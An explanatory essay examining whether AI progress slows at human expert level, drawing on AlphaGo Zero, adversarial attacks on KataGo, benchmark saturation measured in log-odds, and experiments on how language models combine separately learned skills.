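The human-trained network was the weaker player but remained better at predicting human moves. It correctly predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days was much stronger than the three-day version and also predicted more of the professional moves (51.3%), so greater strength didn't always come with worse prediction of human moves. The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of these games. The text describes the human-trained network as better, but the figures show a smaller error for AlphaGo Zero (0.177 against 0.207).

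In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain the result by saying the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The experiment supports this explanation when the method is compared with pure imitation of human games, but it is weaker evidence about programs that start with human games and then continue with self-play. AlphaGo Master trained this way, using the same learning method as AlphaGo Zero, and was already far stronger than every professional.

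AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11 after 40 days of training. Master had learned from human games, but it also used rollouts and features of the position that programmers had chosen by hand, so the human games may not be the reason it lost. The comparison does show that human games were unnecessary. DeepMind estimated that self-play needed only a few more hours of training than learning from experts.

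The head start of a few hours that a program gets from human games hardly matters in Go, where a computer can play millions of games and score each one automatically. Learning from human examples could save years in a field where each attempt is slow or expensive and nobody can quickly tell whether it succeeded.

AlphaGo Zero also acquired its subskills in an unusual order. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups can survive. It rediscovered standard opening sequences that professionals use, and later favored variations they had not known. It learned only late in training to read "ladders", long chases across the board that are among the first things people learn. Its overall strength meanwhile rose smoothly, as one would expect if other subskills could make up for this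 one.

### Imitators that outplay their teachers

Some developers want a program to play like a person. Maia, a family of chess models, learns to predict the moves that people at a given level would make, including their mistakes. Such training doesn't always limit a model to the strength of the players it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a model trained on records of chess games sometimes played better than every player in the records.

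The model assigns a probability to each move a person might make, and Zhang and colleagues proved that favouring the most likely moves can make it play better than the people it learned from. Suppose each player finds the best move 70% of the time, and the mistakes are scattered over many other moves. A model that plays each move as often as the players do also finds the best move 70% of the time, but one that always plays the most common move finds it every time. The advantage disappears in positions where most players make the same mistake.

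A program trained by imitation can therefore play better than the people it learned from, because it can avoid their individual errors. To correct the errors they share, it needs another source of information, such as the results of its own games. After further training through self-play, the first AlphaGo's policy network won more than 80% of games against the version that had only imitated people, with neither using search.

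The network trained only to imitate human moves worked better inside the complete program than the one trained by self-play, although it was weaker on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to find a single best one.

### What kind of human-likeness Go tests

These comparisons test whether learning from people helps a program improve. In Go it helped at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games, soon overtook the program trained only to imitate them. The comparisons don't test whether a brain-like architecture helps, because both programs used the same network, whose design came from image recognition. They also don't test whether evenly matched subskills help, because nobody chose the training methods to make one program's subskills even and the other's uneven.

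On Byrnes's view of what makes a system brain-like, self-play is in one respect more human-like than training on human games, because the program works things out for itself instead of copying. AlphaGo Zero's success gives that view some support. But people also learn from teachers and need far less practice. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in three days. It improved within days because computers play quickly, so its speed is little evidence of how fast a program would improve with a person's amount of experience.

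### A flaw in superhuman programs

KataGo, a free program that many professionals use to study their games, learns through self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

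The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which made KataGo much stronger than any person. More search reduced the losses, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour on good home hardware.

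The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player. It loses to ordinary amateurs, whom KataGo beats.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. Pelrine studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Pelrine also beat a KataGo program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used the same idea against several superhuman programs, so the flaw isn't unique to KataGo.

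### Attempts to repair it

Defending against a known attack is easy. The first attacker that Wang and colleagues trained used a different trick, getting KataGo to end the game too early. Adding one rule about when KataGo could end the game stopped this attacker completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found the ring attack.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that searched only a little. But after more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the same network searching about 4,000 positions per move.

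In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair on later versions of KataGo and tried two of their own. They put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to defend against it. They also built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to check whether the usual type caused the weakness. New attackers beat all of these programs, as the table shows. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

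| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with further practice, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attackers still used rings, of different shapes and sizes. People can barely tell the variants apart and find them all about equally easy to defend against, but the programs had to learn the variants almost one at a time. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched little, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply.

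The repairs did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the version of KataGo from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might solve the problem. The obstacle is the computation needed to find those attacks, which in the nine rounds was 18 times as much as the defences took.

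Because the type of network has been ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never encounter certain positions, so nothing corrects a wrong rule for judging them. This is the strongest argument from Go for learning as people do, because a person who understands how groups get captured can apply the idea to a ring of any shape. But human games alone might not teach a program that understanding, since large rings are rare in them too. Any benefit would be fewer disastrous mistakes rather than faster progress past expert level.

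### Why ordinary play hardly suffers

As in the O-ring model, one bad mistake can lose a game of Go however well a player handles the rest. But a rating averages over many games, so how much a weakness lowers it depends on how often that weakness decides a game. Suppose dangerous rings arose in one in a thousand games between equal players, and KataGo lost all of those games. Its expected score would drop from 50% to 49.95%, which is about a third of an Elo point. The attacker produces a ring in almost every game, and KataGo's score of about 3% against it would put KataGo more than 600 points behind an opponent that loses to amateurs. A single rating therefore can't describe KataGo's results against both equal players and the attacker.

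How much the subskill matters therefore depends on who chooses the positions. Ordinary opponents had no reason to build rings, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the flaw in the three years after KataGo's release, even though many strong players used the program. The first repair was small for the same reason. KataGo's developer set aside only 0.08% of self-play games for it, to preserve the program's strength in normal play. Stockfish's developers similarly had little to gain from making their program recognise fortresses.

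A match in July 2026 gives an idea of how strong KataGo is against conventional play. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked professional, received a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points in each game, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points after choosing an opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the third by 11.5 points, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin thus needed two extra stones and much more time to win a close match, whereas Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, could give a KataGo program nine stones and still win.

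## Benchmark scores as they pass the expert line

Chess and Go ratings have no maximum, but scores on most language model tests, or benchmarks, do. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. Scores flatten near 100% even if models keep improving at the same rate. This flattening, called saturation, is easy to mistake for a barrier at expert level because experts often score fairly high on tests that other experts wrote.

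### Percentages and log-odds

A simple model of a test uses the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula. The chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))), where a is the test-taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Suppose every question has a difficulty of 0, and ability starts at −1 and rises by one unit a year. Over five years, the score rises from 27% to 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. It gains 23 points in each of the first two years but only three in the fifth, although ability rises by the same amount every year.

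Converting scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers, straightens this curve. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 95% has 3, so in the example the log-odds rise by exactly one unit a year. One unit corresponds to about 174 Elo points if each question is treated as an opponent. The correction is exact only if all questions are equally hard, guessing doesn't help and the answer key is right. Real tests usually fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

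### GPQA

GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, with questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% and experts scored 70%. Two years later, OpenAI reported a score of 92% for GPT-5.2. Models gained 31 percentage points to reach the expert score, or about 1.3 in log-odds, and then another 22 points, or about 1.6 in log-odds.

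Dated scores in between show whether the pace changed at the expert line. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has run many models on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions in the GPQA benchmark. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Epoch's October 2026 score for Gemini 4. Each question has four options, so guessing alone earns 25%. The last column of the table rescales the scores so that 25% becomes zero.

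| Model | Date | Score | Points gained per year | Log-odds | Log-odds gained per year | The same, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 42% | – | −0.3 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 54% | 19 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 77% | 47 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87% | 18 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 4 | October 2026 | 96.4% | 7 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

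Models passed the experts' score of 70% in the second half of 2024, when progress was at its fastest. OpenAI had just introduced the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Progress in percentage points later slowed to less than half its original pace, but progress in log-odds was about as fast after the expert line as before it, so the slowdown comes mostly from the percentage scale.

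The expert line depends on which experts answered which questions. LabIndex, another site that collects results, gives 65% for experts in their own field on the original test, 74% after discounting their clear mistakes, and 81.3% on the Diamond questions. If the line is set at 81.3%, models crossed it in March 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84%, and the pace of improvement also hardly changed there.

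Differences between testers can create or hide a bend in such a series. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs. The difference is 0.4 in log-odds, equal to four to five months of progress at the recent pace. Log-odds also magnify small differences between scores near 100%. Gemini 4 gave about seven wrong answers, and three fewer would have raised its log-odds by 0.6.

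Passing experts on GPQA also doesn't show that a model has passed them at science. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, scored 77% on olympiad-style problems and 25% on research tasks. The research tasks may be harder for everyone, so scores from human scientists on the same tasks would help settle whether a weak subskill holds the model back.

### Pictures, puzzles and forecasts

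ImageNet tests whether a program can sort photographs into categories. AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Programs crossed the human range much faster on this task than in chess, but two dates can't show whether progress slowed at the upper end.

On the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of visual logic puzzles, the average person hired online, who is not an expert, solves about 64%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024, or 1.9 in log-odds, compared with 0.6 for the average person. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. When AI passed people on this test therefore depends on how much its users may spend.

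In forecasting, AI has stayed close to the human experts for longer. ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, asks models for the probabilities of future events. The answers can't be in any training data because the events haven't happened yet, as the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* points out. By October 2025, the median member of the public had fallen from second place on the ForecastBench leaderboard to 22nd, behind many models, but the best human forecasters were still ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolates from an earlier trend to estimate that the best AI systems would score about 31 points in July 2026, against 36 for top professionals, and reach parity about six months later. If so, AI will have spent at least 15 months between the median member of the public and the best forecasters.

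That is not especially slow, and two features of forecasting would slow the final approach to expert level whatever the AI's weaknesses. First, chance affects even the best forecaster's score. Forecasts are often scored by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Someone who knows that an event has exactly a 70% chance will still score 0.21 on average, and someone who says 60% will score 0.22. Large differences in skill can therefore produce small differences in score. Second, the human baseline can be hard to beat. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's results objected that they compare a single model with the median forecast of a group, which can be harder to beat than any member of the group because it cancels out many individual errors.

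### FrontierMath and its answer key

FrontierMath consists of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the start of 2025 was 2%, or 24% counting a result OpenAI had just announced for o3. The median forecast in a survey was 40% by the end of the year, and the best score reached 40.7%. Forecasts for the following year were much less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls predicting 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had reached 94% by September 2026.

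Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters. He says he missed because he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the slow trend before 2024 and the faster one after it, and because he had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Log-odds support the second reason. On that scale, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while going from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

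Part of the gain in 2026 came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's audit fixed errors in 42% of the problems, which raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The error rate in the three easier tiers was 43%, so Epoch treats 57% as the highest possible score on the old version. The 40.7% from the end of 2025 was about 71% of that maximum. Measured this way, the rise to 94% is 1.8 in log-odds instead of 3.1.

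Without the audit, scores would probably have stalled a little below 57% in 2026, and many observers might have wrongly concluded that AI had hit a limit in mathematics. By October 2026, Todd recounts, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas.

### Hard questions and limited graders

A few very hard questions can flatten even the log-odds. Suppose 95 questions have a difficulty of 0 and five have a difficulty of 8, and ability again rises by one unit a year. As ability goes from 1 to 6, the yearly gain in log-odds falls from 0.8 to less than 0.2, while the score settles near 95%. Four years later, as the model starts to solve the hard questions, the gain returns to 0.8. If those five questions all need the same subskill, the plateau reflects a weakness in that subskill. But the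 score at which the plateau occurs depends on the share of questions that need the subskill, not on how well experts do.

Graders who are no better than the experts also limit scores, since they may give little credit to a better answer that uses an unexpected approach. Automatic grading has the same problem. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

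Replacing percentages with ratings doesn't solve this problem. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote for the better of two models' answers, and the votes determine an Elo-style rating. In March 2026, the top models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were rated between 1,481 and 1,503, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026). A 22-point gap means voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer 53% of the time. The models may have been that close in ability, but their ratings would also be close if voters could no longer tell which answer was better.

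### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks to see which ones still distinguish the best models. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is the difference that chance would typically produce. The index is near 1 when chance could explain the whole gap, and near 0 when the gap is far larger than chance would produce.

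The top three scores on GPQA Diamond in September 2026 were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*. These scores give a saturation index of 0.99, close to the maximum. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. To keep huge tests from dominating the results, they use the square root of a test's number of questions in place of the number itself. Using the real number would lower the GPQA index from 0.99 to 0.89. Across all the benchmarks, only 18% would stay in the same category out of five, though their order would barely change.

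Age and size predicted saturation best. Of the tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this difference could be due to chance. Larger tests were less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Tests that experts had put together were less saturated than others of similar age. More recent tests may saturate even faster. Stanford HAI reports that models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months.

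These findings give little evidence for or against a barrier at expert level. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the best models have similar scores that are still far from the maximum. A weak subskill that stopped every model near expert level would often appear as stagnation. But the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it could give the same value to five models stuck at 25% as to five models at 95%. Closely matched models may also be improving quickly together, so a slowdown can be detected only from scores over time. Akhtar and colleagues also note that a test can still separate models well after they pass the human score.

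### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the ceiling of any single test by combining scores from 59 benchmarks. Epoch corrects the scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer keys, then fits the S-shaped curve to them. The fit estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. As models approach the top of the easy tests, the harder ones provide most of the information. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

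The index shows no slowdown in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's record score rose from 142.7 in December 2024 (o1) to 155.1 in December 2025 (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5). That is about 13 points in 2025 and a rate of 15 a year in early 2026, although each score is uncertain by about two to four points either way. No model released between then and mid-August set a new record, but two months is too short to indicate a change. Epoch's fitted trend is 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for earlier ones. The index has no human score, but the faster trend began around when models passed the experts on GPQA.

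The acceleration may not extend to every skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found it in the ECI, in an index of mathematics tests, and in time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete. These measures all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and companies train models most intensively. The report found no acceleration in a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. AI companies have not focused their training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

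A combined index also hides weak subskills, much as GPT-5's average of 57% hid its zero for storing new memories. The ECI is more elaborate than an average, but it still gives each model a single ability score, so when models keep scoring low on one test, the index mostly treats that test as difficult. In July 2026, soon after the index reached its record, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI struggles to learn from experience. That test is now one of the 59 in the index. Statistical models that infer several abilities from the same scores can reveal more about weak subskills.

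Single benchmarks have the same limitation on a smaller scale. A test of separate questions is scored by counting right answers, so a weak subskill lowers a model's score only on the questions that need it. In a research project or a long car journey, the same weakness could ruin the whole task. Steady progress past the experts on GPQA is therefore good evidence against a general slowdown at human level, but weak evidence about how subskills combine within a composite task.

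### The choice of axis

The shape of a capability graph depends on the scale of its vertical axis. Suppose AI systems score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive yearly tests, and experts score 3. Progress looks steady on a graph of these scores, but it slows down on a graph of their logarithms and speeds up on a graph of their exponentials. All three graphs rank the systems in the same order, and the test results don't show which one has the right spacing. The ECI rises roughly in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, but the two could be the same progress on different scales.

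This objection also applies to log-odds and the ECI, because their spacing depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The acceleration in the ECI could be partly an artefact. If newer tests respond more sharply to ability than older ones, steady progress would appear to speed up as the newer tests replaced them. The formula allows for such differences, but it can separate them from real acceleration only by assuming that every test follows the same kind of curve. GPQA offers a partial check because its questions stayed the same. Its scores show the jump in late 2024, but after correction for guessing, they rose in 2025 and 2026 at about the same pace as before the jump. This supports a one-off leap more than a lasting acceleration, though faulty questions may have held back the latest scores.

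Rescaling the axis doesn't change the order of systems or the dates on which they pass particular human scores. Skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% on GPQA, according to LabIndex. In Epoch's runs, GPT-4 was below that level in June 2023 with 31%, and o1 was above the experts' 70% eighteen months later. Rescaling also couldn't make a complete stop look like progress, for example if the best models had stayed at 70% for two years.

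Researchers can also compare two designs on the same test by measuring how long each takes to get from one score to another. If a human-like design took three months to get from the experts' score to a given higher score and an alien design took a year, the human-like design would be faster whatever scale the scores were plotted on.

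## Experiments that test subskills separately and together

Researchers can study how subskills combine by testing one model on each part of a task and then on the whole. Suppose a task has two steps, and a model gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 90%. Under the strict weakest-link rule, it should get the whole task right 90% of the time. If its mistakes on the two steps are independent, it should score 85.5%. A score far from both figures would mean that performance on the whole task depends on something besides how well the model does each step alone.

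Another approach is to collect thousands of test answers and see which formula for combining subskills predicts them best. Both kinds of study mostly test small models that anyone can download, and these are far behind the leading systems of late 2026.

### Two skills in one call

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports that language models scored far lower on combined skills than their scores on the separate skills would predict. The researchers taught the models six operations on strings of digits, such as moving the first digit to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. The first operation turns 26647378 into 66473782, and swapping neighbours then gives 66747328. To teach each skill, they left the model itself unchanged and trained a soft prompt, a short block of numbers placed before the input. They trained each of the six soft prompts separately. A second task used six skills that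 changed the name or the total in a record.

The researchers then tested pairs of skills in two ways. In the first, the model applied one skill, then received its own answer and the second skill in a separate call. In the second, it received both skills in a single call and had to give the final result directly. Model sizes in the table are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

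| Task | Model | Right in one call | Right in two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits | Gemma 3, 1 billion | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2.0% | 99.0% |

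Weakness in the individual skills can't explain this gap. The results for the records include only pairs in which the model got each skill right at least 90% of the time by itself. If its mistakes were independent, it should have got both skills right in one call at least 81% of the time, but it did so less than 8% of the time. The 88.2% for the largest digit model includes a training run in which it failed to learn one of the skills. Without that run, the figure is 98.1%, and the skills still interfered with each other in almost every pair.

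Two calls take 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as one and give the models a written intermediate result. The models could therefore combine the skills, but only with this extra help.

The researchers found no single cause of the failures. Putting a gap between a skill and its input disabled most of the digit skills, so they retrained the skills to tolerate filler. On the smallest model, every retrained skill scored 100% alone and kept working through random filler, but when two skills were used together in one call, the median pair got only 0.3% right. On two of the four digit models, a trained block destroyed the first skill, while a random block of the same length and scale usually left it intact. On the other two, the random block often destroyed it too.

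Success depended heavily on which blocks had trained together. When the researchers trained a skill next to particular partner blocks, the median pair got 98.0% right on one Qwen model and 95.3% on another. They then replaced each partner with a separately trained block for the same operation. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but the medians fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. New skills had a median of 100% when combined in one call with operations that the models had practised earlier and that were present while the skill was learned.

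Some of this failure comes from soft prompts rather than from language models in general. When the researchers replaced the blocks with written instructions and two worked examples, the largest record-editing model came within ten points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs. It did well when the two skills changed different fields of the record, but still had trouble with all six pairs where the order of the changes mattered.

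### Supplying the early answers

An experimenter can also do part of the task for the model and see whether it finishes the rest. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) used a large model to split problems into steps and solve each one. It then gave smaller models the answer to the first step, then to the first two, and so on, always leaving at least the last step. One problem involves adding up the eggs Janet uses each day, subtracting them from the total and multiplying the rest by the price. A model that fails when given the sum but succeeds when also told how many eggs remain can evidently do the multiplication.

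An and colleagues interpret such a case as a failure to combine subtraction with multiplication. But the same pattern would appear if the model couldn't do the subtraction at all, so the steps also need separate tests. The method can't show what would happen if someone took over only a later step, because the help always starts with the first.

An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Without help, the models solved 78% to 94% of grade-school mathematics problems, 18% to 46% of problems about dates and times, and 25% to 46% of harder mathematics problems. Help raised the scores on all three tests, especially the two harder ones. The scoring somewhat inflates these gains, because a problem counted as solved if the model succeeded at any level of help, which could mean up to six extra attempts. To check whether the extra attempts alone explained the gains, they replaced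 the supplied answers with meaningless text. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12% in three models, so the answers mattered most.

An and colleagues also kept only the problems that the large model could solve at every level of help, which removed 41% of the harder mathematics problems. This probably removed a disproportionate share of the problems that don't divide neatly into steps, where combining subskills may be hardest.

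On separate tests of the steps in the grade-school problems, the models got 73% to 94% right on multiplying and dividing large numbers, but only 11% to 29% on extracting quantities from text. The same models solved most of the whole problems, even though nearly every word problem requires the solver to find the numbers in the text. These scores would refute the weakest-link rule if they measured the subskills accurately, but it's more likely that the extraction questions were unclear once they had been cut out of their problems, or that the grading was too strict. A low score on an isolated step therefore isn't enough to show that the model lacks the subskill.

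The format of a test can matter just as much. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the chess position after a given move. It got 47.4% right when they drew the board as a grid, but 3.9% when they used a compact standard notation. Both formats contain the same information, so a table of subskills could list this model as mediocre or very poor at following chess moves, depending on the format tested.

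Kim and colleagues also found that training subskills together with the task that needs them helps. A 14-billion-parameter model chose a chess engine's preferred move in 20.6% of positions after training on 100,000 examples of good moves. Adding 200,000 examples about legal moves and their results raised this to 22.6%, while adding 200,000 more examples of good moves raised it to 22.2%. Teaching the subskills separately and combining them only when the model was in use did not bring the same gains.

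### Examples of the parts can hurt

Users more often teach a model a skill by putting a few worked examples into the request than by using soft prompts. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can combine skills learned this way. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". With both signs, "Rich Humble" should become "Proud Poor". The models saw some examples of each operation alone and some of both together, in random order.

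Liu and colleagues tested 12 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on nine such combinations. More examples of the full combination helped, but more examples of the separate operations usually made the models worse at combining them. The average accuracy of one 13-billion-parameter model fell by 7.5% when the number of examples per operation rose from 2 to 30.

The wrong answers suggest that models matched the question to whichever examples looked similar, mainly by the signs. Models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they did so more often when the request contained more examples of it. When Liu and colleagues used different signs for the full combination, extra examples of the separate operations had little effect.

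Showing the intermediate steps in the combined examples did not reliably help, because the models could still apply an operation at the wrong step. Presenting each single-operation example as a combined example with a missing step improved accuracy. So the models could often do the operations but had trouble recognising that the question required both. Most of them were older models that don't reason at length before answering, and newer ones may more easily recognise when both are needed.

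### Is combining a subskill?

A defender of the weakest-link rule could reply that combining skills is also a subskill, and that these models are very bad at it. On this view, a model that gets 95% right on each operation and 5% on the pair has a weakest subskill of 5%, so the rule holds. This is reasonable up to a point, since a learner driver may steer well and change gear well but drift out of the lane when doing both.

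If "combining" is only a name for whatever is missing when a model does worse on a whole task than on its parts, then by calling it a subskill, we can't count any such result against the rule that the weakest subskill caps performance. To be a subskill, combining has to be something a tester can measure separately. For example, a model's success with some pairs of skills should predict its success with other pairs.

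The digit experiments don't support such a general ability, because no single score for combining skills can account for all the results. The same model combined a new skill with a familiar operation almost every time, but hardly ever with another new skill. Replacing one block with another that did the same job equally well could reduce accuracy from 98% to 13%. A theory with a separate score for each ordered pair would need 30 scores for six skills, and it couldn't predict the result for a new pair.

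A system that does better on a whole task than on a subskill the task strictly needs would still disprove the strict rule. A hidden weak subskill can explain why a system does worse on the whole task than on the known subskills, but not why it does better than on one of them. Stockfish comes close to such a case, because it plays superhuman chess despite judging fortresses poorly. A defender of the rule would have to argue that chess doesn't strictly need that judgement.

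Combining subskills may be closer to a general ability in large models that write out their reasoning. Researchers could test this by ranking several models on how well they combine made-up operations, then checking whether the ranking predicts their results on realistic tasks where the models are equally good at each subskill.

Whether combining subskills is a separate limit matters for forecasts. If it is, an AI could beat the experts on every listed subskill and still do worse than they do on the whole task. Developers would then gain little from raising its lowest score. But if the problem goes away once a model writes down its intermediate results, as it did with two calls, it would mainly affect tasks that leave no time to write them down.

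### An offsetting and a non-offsetting formula

Educational testers have long used formulas that infer a student's abilities from a pattern of right and wrong answers. *Misspecifying non-compensatory as compensatory IRT* (2025) gives a general version for tasks that allow offsetting. With two skills it reads:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a1·s1 + a2·s2 + c)))

Here s1 and s2 are the levels of the two skills, a1 and a2 are their weights for a given question, and c is higher for easier questions. Only the weighted sum matters, so enough of one skill can make up for any shortage of the other.

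A non-offsetting formula calculates a separate chance of success for each skill and multiplies them, much as in the O-ring model:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s1 − d1))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(s2 − d2)))

The question's difficulties for the two skills are d1 and d2. Suppose a model has skill levels of 2 and −2, both weights are one, and c and both difficulties are zero. The offsetting formula gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the non-offsetting formula gives it 10%. If the stronger skill rises from 2 to 6, the chance rises to 98% under the offsetting formula but only to 12% under the non-offsetting one, which is the chance of success on the weaker skill alone.

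### Planning puzzles

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such formulas on 1,040 questions about planning. Some questions ask which actions are possible in a situation or what an action would change. Others ask whether any sequence of actions can reach a certain state, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. Eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters answered the questions, most of them under several conditions, such as with and without written reasoning.

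The table compares three formulas. Huang and colleagues tested each formula's predictions by fitting it to some of the answers and using it to predict the rest. The AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower values are better.

| Formula | Correct predictions | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | 84.7% | 21,245 |
| Two abilities, offsetting | 84.7% | 23,033 |
| Two abilities, non-offsetting | 86.1% | 20,978 |

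The non-offsetting formula fits best, and Huang and colleagues conclude that strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in the other. The results support two abilities over one, but they don't rule out offsetting, because the study's offsetting formula gives both abilities the same weight in every question. Only the sum of the two abilities then matters, so the formula is just the one-ability formula with more parameters and was almost guaranteed not to predict better. A fairer comparison would use an offsetting formula that lets each question weight the abilities differently, as the general formula above does.

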